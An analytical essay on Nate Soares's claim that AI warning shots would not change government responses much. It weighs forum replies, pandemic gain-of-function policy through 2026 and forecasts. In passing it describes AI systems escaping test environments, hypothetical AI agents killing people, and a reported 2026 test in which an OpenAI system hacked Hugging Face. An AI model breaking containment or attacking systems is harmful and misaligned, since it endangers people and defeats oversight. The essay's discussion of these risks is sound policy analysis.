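# Nate Soares's "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much"

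## What Soares argued in October 2022

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) is a short essay by Nate Soares about how governments would react if an AI system visibly caused, or nearly caused, a disaster. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He posted the essay on 6 October 2022 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, and a copy appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. MIRI (2025) says it works to understand and prepare for the transition to a world with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its leading figures think this transition will probably kill everyone if it continues on its present course.

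Soares addressed the essay largely to effective altruists (EAs), members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Some of them worked on pandemic policy and on AI policy. Many expected that a frightening event would eventually alert governments to the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Soares's MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger thought that a good number of them had built their whole AI strategy on this expectation. Another EA Forum post, *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, likens such an event to troops riding to the rescue. If the expectation is sound, advocates can draft their proposals and wait for the event. Otherwise, they need a plan that works even if governments never recognize the danger.

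### What counts as a warning shot

In this debate, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could show people that advanced AI is dangerous. Writers differ on how much harm it must do. Bensinger set a high threshold, requiring people to believe that AI has caused "a very large amount of destruction". As a rough guide, he suggested an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which would mean hundreds of deaths. Under his definition, an event can count even if AI did not actually cause it, or if the AI acted as its makers wished.

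*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an EA Forum post, defines a warning shot more loosely, as a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) that does not threaten human survival. An AI that broke out of a test environment and did no damage would count under this definition but not under Bensinger's. Participants in other forum discussions have measured warning shots by their effect on opinion, and one proposal required the event to change the minds of half of all current sceptics. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, lists properties that help an event to work as a warning. It should come early enough for people to act on it, make a visceral impression, happen too suddenly for society to get used to it gradually, and surprise those who see it.

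Soares does not define "warning shot". His main example, COVID-19, was an enormous disaster, but he also writes of "pandemic near-misses", so he seems to have meant the argument to cover both. By his reasoning, near-misses are less likely to prompt governments to act, since governments that did not act after a disaster have even less reason to act when nothing terrible has happened.

### The argument in steps

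Soares's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Early in 2021 he advised EAs to do all they could to make government "sane around biorisk" after COVID-19, because this was a practice run for AI. He named a test. If the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as spreading more easily) after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, it would not agree to restrain AI research either.
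2. The pandemic problem is far easier. Governments often pay for the laboratories themselves, and the interest behind the dangerous work amounts to "half-a-dozen researchers" who find it exciting and possibly useful. Behind AI stand enormous economic forces that favour ignoring safety and rushing ahead. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe is also murkier and more abstract, whereas everyone had just lived through a pandemic.
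3. Despite "valiant effort", EAs achieved "approximately nothing". No global ban on gain-of-function research was near, nor any equivalent feat of coordination that specialists might think a better target. The government went on funding research that made matters worse and put no serious money into what would help, such as vaccine infrastructure.
4. Governments that failed this test should therefore not be expected to pass the harder one, even after a warning shot.

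The inference assumes that whoever fails at an easier task will fail at a harder one of the same kind. By Soares's account, he stated the test before anyone knew the result, which counts in its favour because he did not choose a failure afterwards to suit his conclusion. The third step has the least support. He names no campaign, bill or budget request behind the words "valiant effort", and readers of the EA Forum copy of the post soon asked what anyone had tried. The inference also assumes that pandemic policy and AI policy are tasks of the same kind, which commenters disputed within days.

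### Two replies that Soares considers

Soares then considers two reasons people gave him for staying hopeful. The first is that the government interventions needed to make AI go well may be neither large nor precise. He says he doesn't really understand this view and offers two guesses at it. Perhaps AI will go well by default, and government only has to avoid breaking up a careful company under antitrust law just before it succeeds. Or perhaps everything depends on keeping authoritarian regimes from developing it first, and governments are good at opposing such regimes. He doubts he could state the position in a way its supporters would recognise. This is candid, but it gives no reason to reject the view that a modest, familiar measure would be enough.

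He engages more closely with the argument from seniority. According to this argument, EAs had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years, and they were young and little known among governments' many advisers. After another twenty years they would hold senior posts, and the next crisis might go differently. If inexperience explains the failure of 2021, we can infer little from it about what experienced advisers could do. Soares has "some sympathy" for this, but he doubts that sensible advisers have much influence, and he would like a test of the idea as decisive as the one he believes the pandemic provided. Until then, he writes, anyone who relies on a government awakening has to explain why the voices of reason should be so much louder and more effective in 2041 than in 2021. He compares the hope to a party member's confidence that the party will become popular, take power and carry out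 its programme.

The seniority argument also depends on advisers having twenty years to become senior. Bensinger suspected that AGI might arrive sooner, and advisers who are still junior when it does will be no more useful than they were in 2021.

### How far the conclusion goes

The title qualifies the conclusion with "probably" and "much", and Soares does not predict that governments will do nothing. He grants that one can defend the claim that "we never needed government support anyway". He objects to believing both that government help is necessary and that a warning shot will bring it, without giving a reason to expect the change. He says this position is no longer "very defensible" in isolation, which shifts the burden of proof onto the optimists.

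Soares never defines "sane", so it is hard to tell how much governments would have to do. His examples, a global ban or something equally ambitious, suggest a demanding standard. The nearest workable term is an adequate response, meaning government action large and well aimed enough to lower the risk of catastrophe substantially. A new agency, a reporting rule or a round of hearings could follow an AI disaster without meeting that standard, and so would not refute his conclusion. This vagueness makes the argument easier to defend, but it also makes it hard to say in advance what would refute it.

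A commenter defending Soares on the EA Forum copy of the essay stated his standard more explicitly. According to the commenter, Soares thinks AGI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, including nuclear weapons and the Y2K computer bug. To place much hope in governments, one would therefore want clear signs that EAs can get at least one of them to perform better than any government ever has. COVID-19 matters because it may have been the last comparable chance to look for such signs before AGI, but it isn't proof that governments always fail. The commenter added that Soares puts more of his hope in companies, which he thinks are less far from meeting this standard. The essay itself discusses only governments, and several commenters replied that they had always expected a warning shot to influence the AI companies.

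### The law of continued failure

Soares says almost nothing about what governments would do the day after a warning shot. He closes by referring readers to the "law of continued failure" and to Bensinger's thoughts on the topic.

The law comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a country that protects all its bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number stored in plain text, a stand-in for the American Social Security number. Then a leak exposes a hundred million of these numbers. He argues that the country still won't fix the system, because a country able to react well to the leak would have been able to avoid the mistake in the first place. People who make many mistakes at once don't know which of their thoughts are wrong, so they can't tell from a shock which ones to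 drop.

The rest of Yudkowsky's essay explains why the shock itself may be unclear. He recalls a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did not report it. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because everyone learns at once that leaving is socially acceptable. He predicted that AI would produce only ambiguous signs, like the smoke, and that experts would keep arguing about them until the end.

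MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a start-up whose chief has no feel for computer security, gives a second version of the law in terms of odds. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, which is still negligible. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. This version fits Soares's title better than the original, because a warning shot could improve government behaviour considerably and still leave the outcome almost unchanged if governments start far enough from success.

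Yudkowsky makes an exception for systems that already do most of the important things right and fail in only one or two steps, which may well recover after a shock. The law's prediction for a government therefore depends on whether it is one of these systems, which optimists and pessimists disagree about and the law cannot settle. Yudkowsky also offers little evidence. Apart from the password example, he cites MIRI's early fundraising, when people who planned to donate "next year" would quite often still be planning to donate "next year" a year later. This is a fair observation about procrastination, but it is weak evidence of how states behave after disasters.

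### How a reaction could do harm

Bensinger explained his view at length on Facebook, in reply to someone who asked whether a warning shot might happen, and later copied it to LessWrong and the EA Forum. He worried more about a reaction that makes things worse than about inaction.

Some of the damage would come from regulation. The strictest rules would probably appear where developers already take safety most seriously, and would slow those developers more than their reckless rivals. Bensinger regarded DeepMind, which he then saw as the frontrunner, as unusually willing to think about AI risk, so he expected any shake-up to replace it with a worse one. Software is also hard to regulate, and ideas on a whiteboard are even harder, so governments are left with blunt measures that slow everything down. If a state banned or took over private work and then built AGI itself, he thought the result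 would probably be worse than the status quo.

He also worried about the timing, because people need years to form an accurate picture of a problem like this one, and a disaster would only frighten them. The rules and habits they adopt in the first rush could persist long after they understand the problem better. Frightened people also reason badly, fall out with their allies and race one another. Many machine-learning researchers might respond to a public backlash by turning against the whole idea of AI safety. Some onlookers would instead conclude from the disaster that such a powerful technology deserves far more investment.

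The list rests on a general argument that a good outcome requires many things to be right at once, so a large random change is more likely to break something that works than to fix something that doesn't. If ten conditions each had a one-in-ten chance of coming right by luck, all ten would do so once in ten billion tries. The argument is very broad, since it counts against almost any big change that nobody is steering. When a reader objected that a warning shot is useful information and hardly random, Bensinger agreed, but he still thought any large effect might go in an unexpected direction. He also accepted that a gamble can make sense when the prospects are bad enough, and he thought they were very bad.

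The essay cites Bensinger's worry in support, but it differs from Soares's. Soares's evidence is that governments did too little after a pandemic, while Bensinger fears that they will do a great deal and aim it badly. Harsh, clumsy rules after an AI disaster would confirm Bensinger's fear and fit poorly with the comparison to COVID-19, even though neither man would call the rules sane.

Bensinger was also less certain than his long list might suggest. The LessWrong user lc had argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* that the public would punish the industry. Bensinger answered that nobody knows, and that a warning shot could plausibly either delay AGI or hasten it. He was more confident that a warning shot would not move civilisation from massive failure to reasonable competence unless civilisation was already close to competence. Elsewhere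 he gave rough estimates, which he called very unreliable. Supposing that AGI was due in 2050 and had a 1% chance of going well, he gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85% chance of having no major effect, 12% of making things a lot worse and 3% of making them a lot better. The most helpful event he could picture was a huge accident with some narrow AI system, 20 to 40 years before AGI, that made it respectable for serious technical people to discuss frightening outcomes and perhaps gained five years.

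## Whether governments learned from COVID-19

Soares was largely right in October 2022 that the United States had neither banned gain-of-function research nor put serious money into defences such as vaccine infrastructure. The US government has since prohibited federal funding for much of this research, so Soares's phrase "approximately nothing" no longer describes its policy. Its record on preparedness remains poor.

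### The record in October 2022

The United States had restricted gain-of-function research before COVID-19 and then relaxed the restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* says the term entered policy debates in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 bird flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) says expert advisers then had to choose between publishing such work in full and not publishing it at all. *High Risk Research* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the government paused funding in autumn 2014 for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

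The pause ended in 2017, when a new framework allowed funding to resume if a panel in the health department vetted the riskiest proposals. The panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

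COVID-19 did not quickly change any of this. A 2021 Senate bill to halt federal funding stalled. The same month Soares published his post, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) described the 2017 framework in the *New York Times* as still in force. Critics of the framework complained that officials assessed proposals largely in secret and ignored projects without government money.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post gave a better example about preparedness than any in the post itself. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included roughly $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, which was cut as the plan shrank into the Inflation Reduction Act. The commenter blamed a lack of grassroots support and thought the White House could have pressed Congress harder. In his view, the preparedness lobby had enough connections to get the money onto the agenda but too little power to keep it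 there. Another commenter noted that smaller sums, perhaps $500 million or $2 billion, seemed to have survived or to be still under discussion, and thought that would be a significant win.

A commenter working from the UK remembered the period quite differently. They came away thinking that policy was easy to influence and the work was effective, and regretted only that so few people were doing it. One person's impression is weak evidence, but Soares's own evidence came mainly from the United States.

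Soares may also have judged governments too early. One commenter with experience of institutional reform wrote that activists outside EA normally allow six to ten years for a significant law and expect several failures along the way. Soares had allowed less than two years. CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* notes that the White House and the health department were already reconsidering the rules on such research around the end of 2022.

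### From stricter review to a ban on funding

The Biden administration published a new oversight policy in May 2024. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he disliked how little the public would learn about the reviews. Scientists who worried that controls would hinder useful virus research were also largely optimistic. But agencies such as NIH would still decide which of their own projects needed the stricter review. According to Britschgi, the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

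Progress on other reforms was uneven. In 2023, GAO recommended that the health department standardise its terms and explain its reviews to the public, and by December 2025 the department had done neither. Over the preceding decade, however, federal departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research. This record suggests that the bureaucracy was slow, which is a milder criticism than Soares's.

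On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, cut off funding for such work in "countries of concern" like China, and told agencies to suspend existing projects until a permanent policy was ready. Within two days, NIH stopped considering new grants for the work. It took action against existing grants in June, with its *Implementation Update* (2025), and suspended 40 experiments in July.

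The White House science office missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for publishing the permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before losing that job in August, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Britschgi suggested that the officials responsible were busy with other things, including AI policy. The policy eventually appeared, dated 20 July 2026, ten and a half months late.

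### How the 2026 policy works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets two conditions for a ban on funding. The first is that an experiment aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
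2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. helping it to resist drugs and other measures, or to escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second condition is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a heavy loss of farm trade. Earlier rules relied on lists of agents. The new definition covers any microorganism or infectious material that can cause disease or other harm, so much more depends on judgement.

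Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. If a project might meet it, the scientist and a review committee at the home institution prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for changing the experiment so that no prohibited work occurs. A single government-wide review body then examines the case, normally within 90 days, to make sure that the project falls outside the definition. The project can receive money only after that review.

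This means the agency that wants to fund the work no longer makes the first judgement, a change critics had sought for years. But the body is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and the agency makes the decision after receiving its recommendation. Nickels had told Britschgi that the arguments inside NIH in 2025 were mostly about how much the public would see and whether parts of government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final text allows faster review in emergencies and national security cases, but those projects still need review.

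Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop it at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared their work exempt.

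### What the policy leaves out

The ban covers federal money. Institutions that receive it must also report privately funded work of this kind, but for other institutions the safeguards are only "strongly encouraged". According to a footnote, stopping all such research by US entities would take a statute. Members of Congress have proposed partial remedies, including the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Without legislation, a later administration could replace the policy as easily as this one replaced the policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

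Purely computational research is exempt too, even when it produces designs for novel biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. For the computational work, the White House will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this provision with an outright ban.

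Agencies had also not finished implementing the policy. They had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and have until 16 January 2027 to issue their own implementing rules. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for agency guidance in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes. The list was current enough to include an NIH notice from 16 November, so NIH had probably missed the deadline. The National Science Foundation had drafted award rules that adopt the new term, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

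NIH has been quicker with a related measure. On 13 November it issued guidance requiring its grant holders, from July 2027, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. For gain-of-function research, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every previously flagged project on hold until the agency sets its own requirements, so the 2025 suspension still applies to those laboratories.

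### A dispute about aim

Few of the critics object to regulation itself. Lipsitch told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health in 2025 that he would have been "95% supportive" of the executive order had the Bush or Biden administration written it, but that he worried about how the Trump administration would carry it out. A year later, he thought the finished policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon's (2026) *Science* article, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had been fairly positive about the 2024 rules, told Reardon that the new ones seemed intended to "put a chill" on all infectious-disease research.

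The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between prohibited research and research needing review is unclear. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training. Lipsitch shares the complaint about vagueness, which makes it harder to dismiss as a scientists' society defending its members' funding. Gronvall adds the practical difficulty that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict its result.

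The critics' best evidence is the list of 40 suspended projects. About half involve tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous outbreak. NIH also halted some antibody studies that do not use pathogens directly, but the list contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and fierce critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "nullified" the order by failing to report their own projects. He counted dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that should have stopped.

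If Ebright is right, NIH has so far stopped harmless work and let the dangerous work continue. The review body could correct this, since its members will not be judging projects they funded. But it could also inherit the same list and vague definition.

It is unclear how much the country would lose from a ban. GAO found broad agreement that the research carries safety and security risks and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. A well-aimed ban might therefore do little harm, while one that stops tuberculosis research would be harmful and do little to prevent the next pandemic.

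### Vaccines, preparedness and the WHO agreement

Soares's other complaint has held up better. In 2023 the US government committed about $5 billion to Project NextGen, a programme for improved COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. But in August 2025 the health department, by then led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually fast, which makes them nearly an ideal example of the infrastructure Soares wanted.

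International preparedness has improved in some ways and worsened in others. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, a real achievement in coordination that took more than three years to negotiate. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research, and negotiators left the hardest question, how countries should share pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex that they had to settle before the agreement could open for signature. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not join. Its departure has also damaged existing programmes. According to the biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report (2025), it was largely why the global campaign against polio faced a 30% budget cut in 2026 and a $1.7 billion shortfall through 2029.

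### How the evidence now stands

A reader asked Soares in 2022 whether he would think more highly of warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. They did not, and the ban on funding took nearly four years. Soares had also set a stricter test, a ban that the whole world agreed on. The American policy only "encourages global cessation", so he can fairly say that the world has still not passed his test.

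Soares can no longer fairly treat the government's failure to do much by 2022 as final. Six and a half years after the pandemic began, it prohibited funding for a whole category of research. By the activists' standards, that is a normal amount of time for a major reform. Whether it is fast enough depends on how much time there is to respond, and it would be too slow for a crisis that lasts two years.

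The reasons behind the ban complicate both sides' arguments. Kennedy and the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, have both said that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. Other scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If they are right, COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories only in that it showed how much harm any new pandemic can do, and the sensible response was mostly to strengthen vaccines and surveillance, areas where Washington has been cutting. Officials would then have responded forcefully to a mistaken account of the disaster, which would be closer to Bensinger's fear of a large, badly aimed reaction than to Soares's complaint of inaction.

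The route to the ban also looks more like Soares's comparison with a party that hopes to win power than like the route he was judging, in which advisers gradually gain influence. In 2025, people who shared the critics' view of gain-of-function research took over the health department and NIH. An optimist could conclude that a disaster may keep shaping politics for years, until people who care about it reach office. But the new officials brought their own theory of what had gone wrong. Even with the president's support, they missed their deadline and, if Ebright is right, NIH's own virology staff successfully resisted them.

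## Whether failure on pandemics predicts failure on AI

Soares infers that governments that failed at the easier task, handling pandemics, would also fail at the harder one, handling AI. That inference could fail even if everything he wrote about pandemic policy in 2022 was true, and it has at least one plausible counterexample if treated as a strict rule. Failure on pandemics is still some reason for pessimism about governments, though a weaker one than Soares suggests, and it is almost no evidence of how AI companies would react.

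### How much one failure proves

In the top-rated comment on LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is objectively harder, because governments are "big and diverse and crazy". He noted that COVID-19 was only one example, and therefore kept some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sensibly about AGI. He added that historical examples would make the objection much more convincing, and asked for the best three.

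Two other commenters disagreed about how strong the objection was. Vaniver thought it worked against a logical rule but not a probabilistic one, since failing at things that seem easy is surely evidence that one can't do things that seem hard. Mau agreed that such failures were some evidence, but thought they fell well short of showing that policy probably can't succeed.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose we give governments a 20% chance of being able to respond adequately to AI. Suppose also that governments with this ability would still fail the pandemic test half the time, because the two tasks are only loosely related, while governments without it would fail 95% of the time. Learning that they failed should then lower our estimate from 20% to about 12%. If the tasks are so alike that capable governments would fail the pandemic test only 10% of the time, the estimate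 falls below 3%. The strength of Soares's evidence therefore depends mostly on how closely competence with pandemics tracks competence with AI, and he gives no reason to think the two are closely related.

### Harder things that governments have done

Mau's counterexample was nuclear weapons, which have spread very slowly even though states have much stronger reasons to want them than to want gain-of-function research. LawrenceC, another commenter, agreed that limiting their spread was probably the harder achievement, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, protected many of those states, and could put pressure on them. Mau replied that governments had still failed at one thing and succeeded at something harder. If that ranking of difficulty is right, the example is enough to refute the strict rule.

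The other examples are less impressive. Kaj Sotala recalled that the futurist Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and found that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and few people want to clone humans. CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, had good substitutes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of events that activists used to press for regulation, dates the discovery of the ozone hole to 1985 and the treaty phasing out CFCs to 1987. But scientists had described the danger in 1974, and the chemical industry fought regulation for about a decade, until DuPont had profitable alternatives. AI has no such substitute, and LawrenceC thought it would be more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban.

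Sandberg's rule also supports Soares's argument in one respect. Hardly anyone wants gain-of-function research, so under the rule it should have been easy to ban, but in 2022 it was still legal and publicly funded. The later American ban on funding this research fits the rule better.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, sometimes before anything went wrong. They included the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. These cases suggest that governments sometimes act in time. However, the remedy for Y2K was clear and nobody profited from leaving the bug in place, whereas AI companies profit from continuing to develop AI. The commenter also cited the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. That response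 included the invasion of Iraq, so it is better evidence that governments can act forcefully than that they can direct their action at the right target.

The commenter jacob_cannell recalled that physicists persuaded Western governments to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, and that the governments responded by racing to build one. If officials come to believe that AI is as powerful as its critics fear, they may likewise want more of it.

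Bensinger answered the whole list by claiming that no government has ever solved a problem as hard as AGI, and he quoted Yudkowsky on how nuclear weapons differ. Yudkowsky argued that not every country can mine uranium, that centrifuges were difficult to build, and that the few great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread. He added that bombs did not produce "streams of gold" and then ignite the atmosphere when someone turned the stream up past an unknown threshold.

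This reply preserves Soares's conclusion but somewhat weakens his argument for it. If AI demands more than any government has ever managed, we could have been pessimistic without looking at pandemic policy. Bensinger more or less accepted this, calling the claim "overdetermined". The disagreement is then about how much governments need to do, which we cannot learn from COVID-19.

Some commenters thought less was needed than Soares assumed. Mau noted that only a few countries control critical stages of chip production, so those governments could shape AI development everywhere for a time without a global agreement. LawrenceC added that the US government already knew how to carry out many of the proposed measures, such as sanctions on China. Getting these might even be easier than stopping officials from making a $600,000 grant of a kind they had made for years.

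But familiar measures may not help. LawrenceC's examples included breaking up large technology companies, and ChristianKl objected that this would intensify the race between developers. LawrenceC also thought that officials in Washington took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because they saw it as a national security issue. quanticle replied that they mainly wanted to beat China. LawrenceC's examples weaken the claim that AI is harder than pandemics in every respect, but they don't show that governments would choose the right measures.

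### A company to blame

Four months before Soares's essay, lc (2022) argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that COVID-19 was the wrong comparison. lc wrote that the public sees only "boring institutional failures" when a disease kills people, but sees a company and an industry to punish when a machine does. lc's example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It did not conclusively kill anyone, yet by lc's account it led to so much regulation that new American reactors became uneconomic.

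In the comments, lc described how an AI warning shot might go. A large technology company releases an agent that is clever enough to plan but not to do original research, and customers install it in infrastructure and military equipment. A group of these agents then attacks and kills many people. Politicians compete to condemn the company, which closes its AI research, and Congress creates a regulator like the one for medicines. The post compares this response to the one after 11 September, which included "a war in the wrong country" but also a vastly expanded security state.

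Three Mile Island supports only part of this. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and that the industry already faced serious economic problems. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a case study written for a Stanford summer fellowship, likewise attributes much or all of the 1980s slowdown to economic trends and earlier regulation. Even after reforms, the nuclear regulator often failed to inspect plants. The industry's self-regulation worked better because its staff understood the technology.

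The accident did change public opinion. Before it, about 60% of Americans supported building nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% took each side. Earlier American accidents that killed people had attracted far less attention. The case study attributes much of the reaction to *The China Syndrome*, a film released less than two weeks earlier about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, and to television, which devoted 40% of its evening news to the accident in the first week. A harmless accident can therefore alarm the public if it happens at the right moment. However, it may only speed up an industry's decline that is already under way, and the AI industry is booming.

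Soares's supporters could also reply that it may not be clear who is to blame for a disaster. The commenter Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. In his scenario, some experts say that an AI hacked the controls, while others suspect terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points fairly convincingly to an AI, but the story is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was. Another commenter, burmesetheater, added that powerful people care much more about AI than about gain-of-function research, so they would put more effort into explaining the disaster away.

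An AI-assisted pandemic would be especially hard to trace. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that the pathogen might look natural, and that its maker could spread the work over several accounts and AI models so that no company had a full record. In other cases, people might blame the police force that deployed an armed robot, or the foreign state behind a cyberattack, rather than the AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected some people to conclude that one company's chief executive was evil and that AI in general was fine.

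People can disagree about what went wrong even when everyone knows which company was involved. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the incident would finally lead to safety regulation. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel complained that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to its model.

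Punishing companies would not necessarily stop the most dangerous work. burmesetheater observed that the strongest objections to nuclear technology had concerned weapons, yet military programmes had largely escaped regulation. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on selling powerful chips to the public while the leading laboratories carried on. lc thought regulation would still cause real delay, because most of the relevant researchers were in the United States and Britain and few could move abroad and keep their funding.

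I find lc's distinction persuasive. It gives a specific reason why governments might act after an AI disaster when they did not after a pandemic, and it fits well with the fact that officials who blamed a laboratory eventually banned gain-of-function funding. But lc predicted harsh regulation, not an adequate response, and agreed with Bensinger that civilisation would not handle the underlying technical problem reasonably even if it tried. The objection therefore weakens the argument that governments would fail to act on AI because they failed to act on pandemics, but it does little to answer Soares's doubts about whether they would respond sanely.

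### Companies and researchers as the audience

Several AI safety researchers replied that they had never counted on governments. Evan Hubinger mainly hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah expected one to show that the risk was real, which would draw more people into research on preventing misalignment and make companies more willing to use the results. Thomas Larsen basically agreed with Soares about governments, but thought machine-learning researchers mattered more and would be easier to persuade.

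Larsen and the forecaster Eli Lifland each estimated the value of a warning shot. Lifland made his forecast before reading Larsen's. Both multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The table combines Lifland's two middle steps, a 50% chance that the AI safety community has a good plan and a 35% chance that it has enough influence to get it carried out.

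| Step | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond as hoped | 80% | 17.5% |
| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All of these happen | under 5.6% | 0.66% |
| The last two, given a warning shot | 56% | about 0.9% |

Lifland thought a warning shot was at least seven times as likely as Larsen did, yet his final estimate is less than an eighth of Larsen's upper limit. They differ most on the last step, whether a good response would be enough, which Lifland put at 5% and Larsen at 70%. Swapping those two numbers would raise Lifland's total to about 9% and lower Larsen's to at most 0.4%. Most of the gap therefore comes from this step rather than from whether anyone would respond.

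The two totals also measure different things. Larsen estimated the chance that a warning shot happens, society moves resources into safety, and this is enough to produce safe AGI in time. That total can include worlds that would have gone well anyway. Lifland considered only worlds heading for disaster and estimated how often a warning shot would save them. His last step should be lower for that reason alone, so we can't tell from the figures who was more optimistic overall. Both warned that their numbers were rough.

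Habryka disputed Larsen's inputs. Larsen had written that OpenAI had about 100 people making its systems more capable and about 30 working on alignment, and expected a warning shot to shift most of the company's resources to alignment. Habryka did not believe that 30 people at OpenAI were working on "making AI not kill everyone", and offered to bet against Larsen's 80% figure. If that figure were 20%, Larsen's total would fall to at most 1.4%.

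None of this contradicts Soares's evidence, which concerns only governments. The question becomes whether companies would respond, and pandemic policy is little help in answering that. The companies with the best evidence of a near-miss may also have the most to lose by publicising it, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. If stopping the race requires rules that bind everyone, it still depends on governments.

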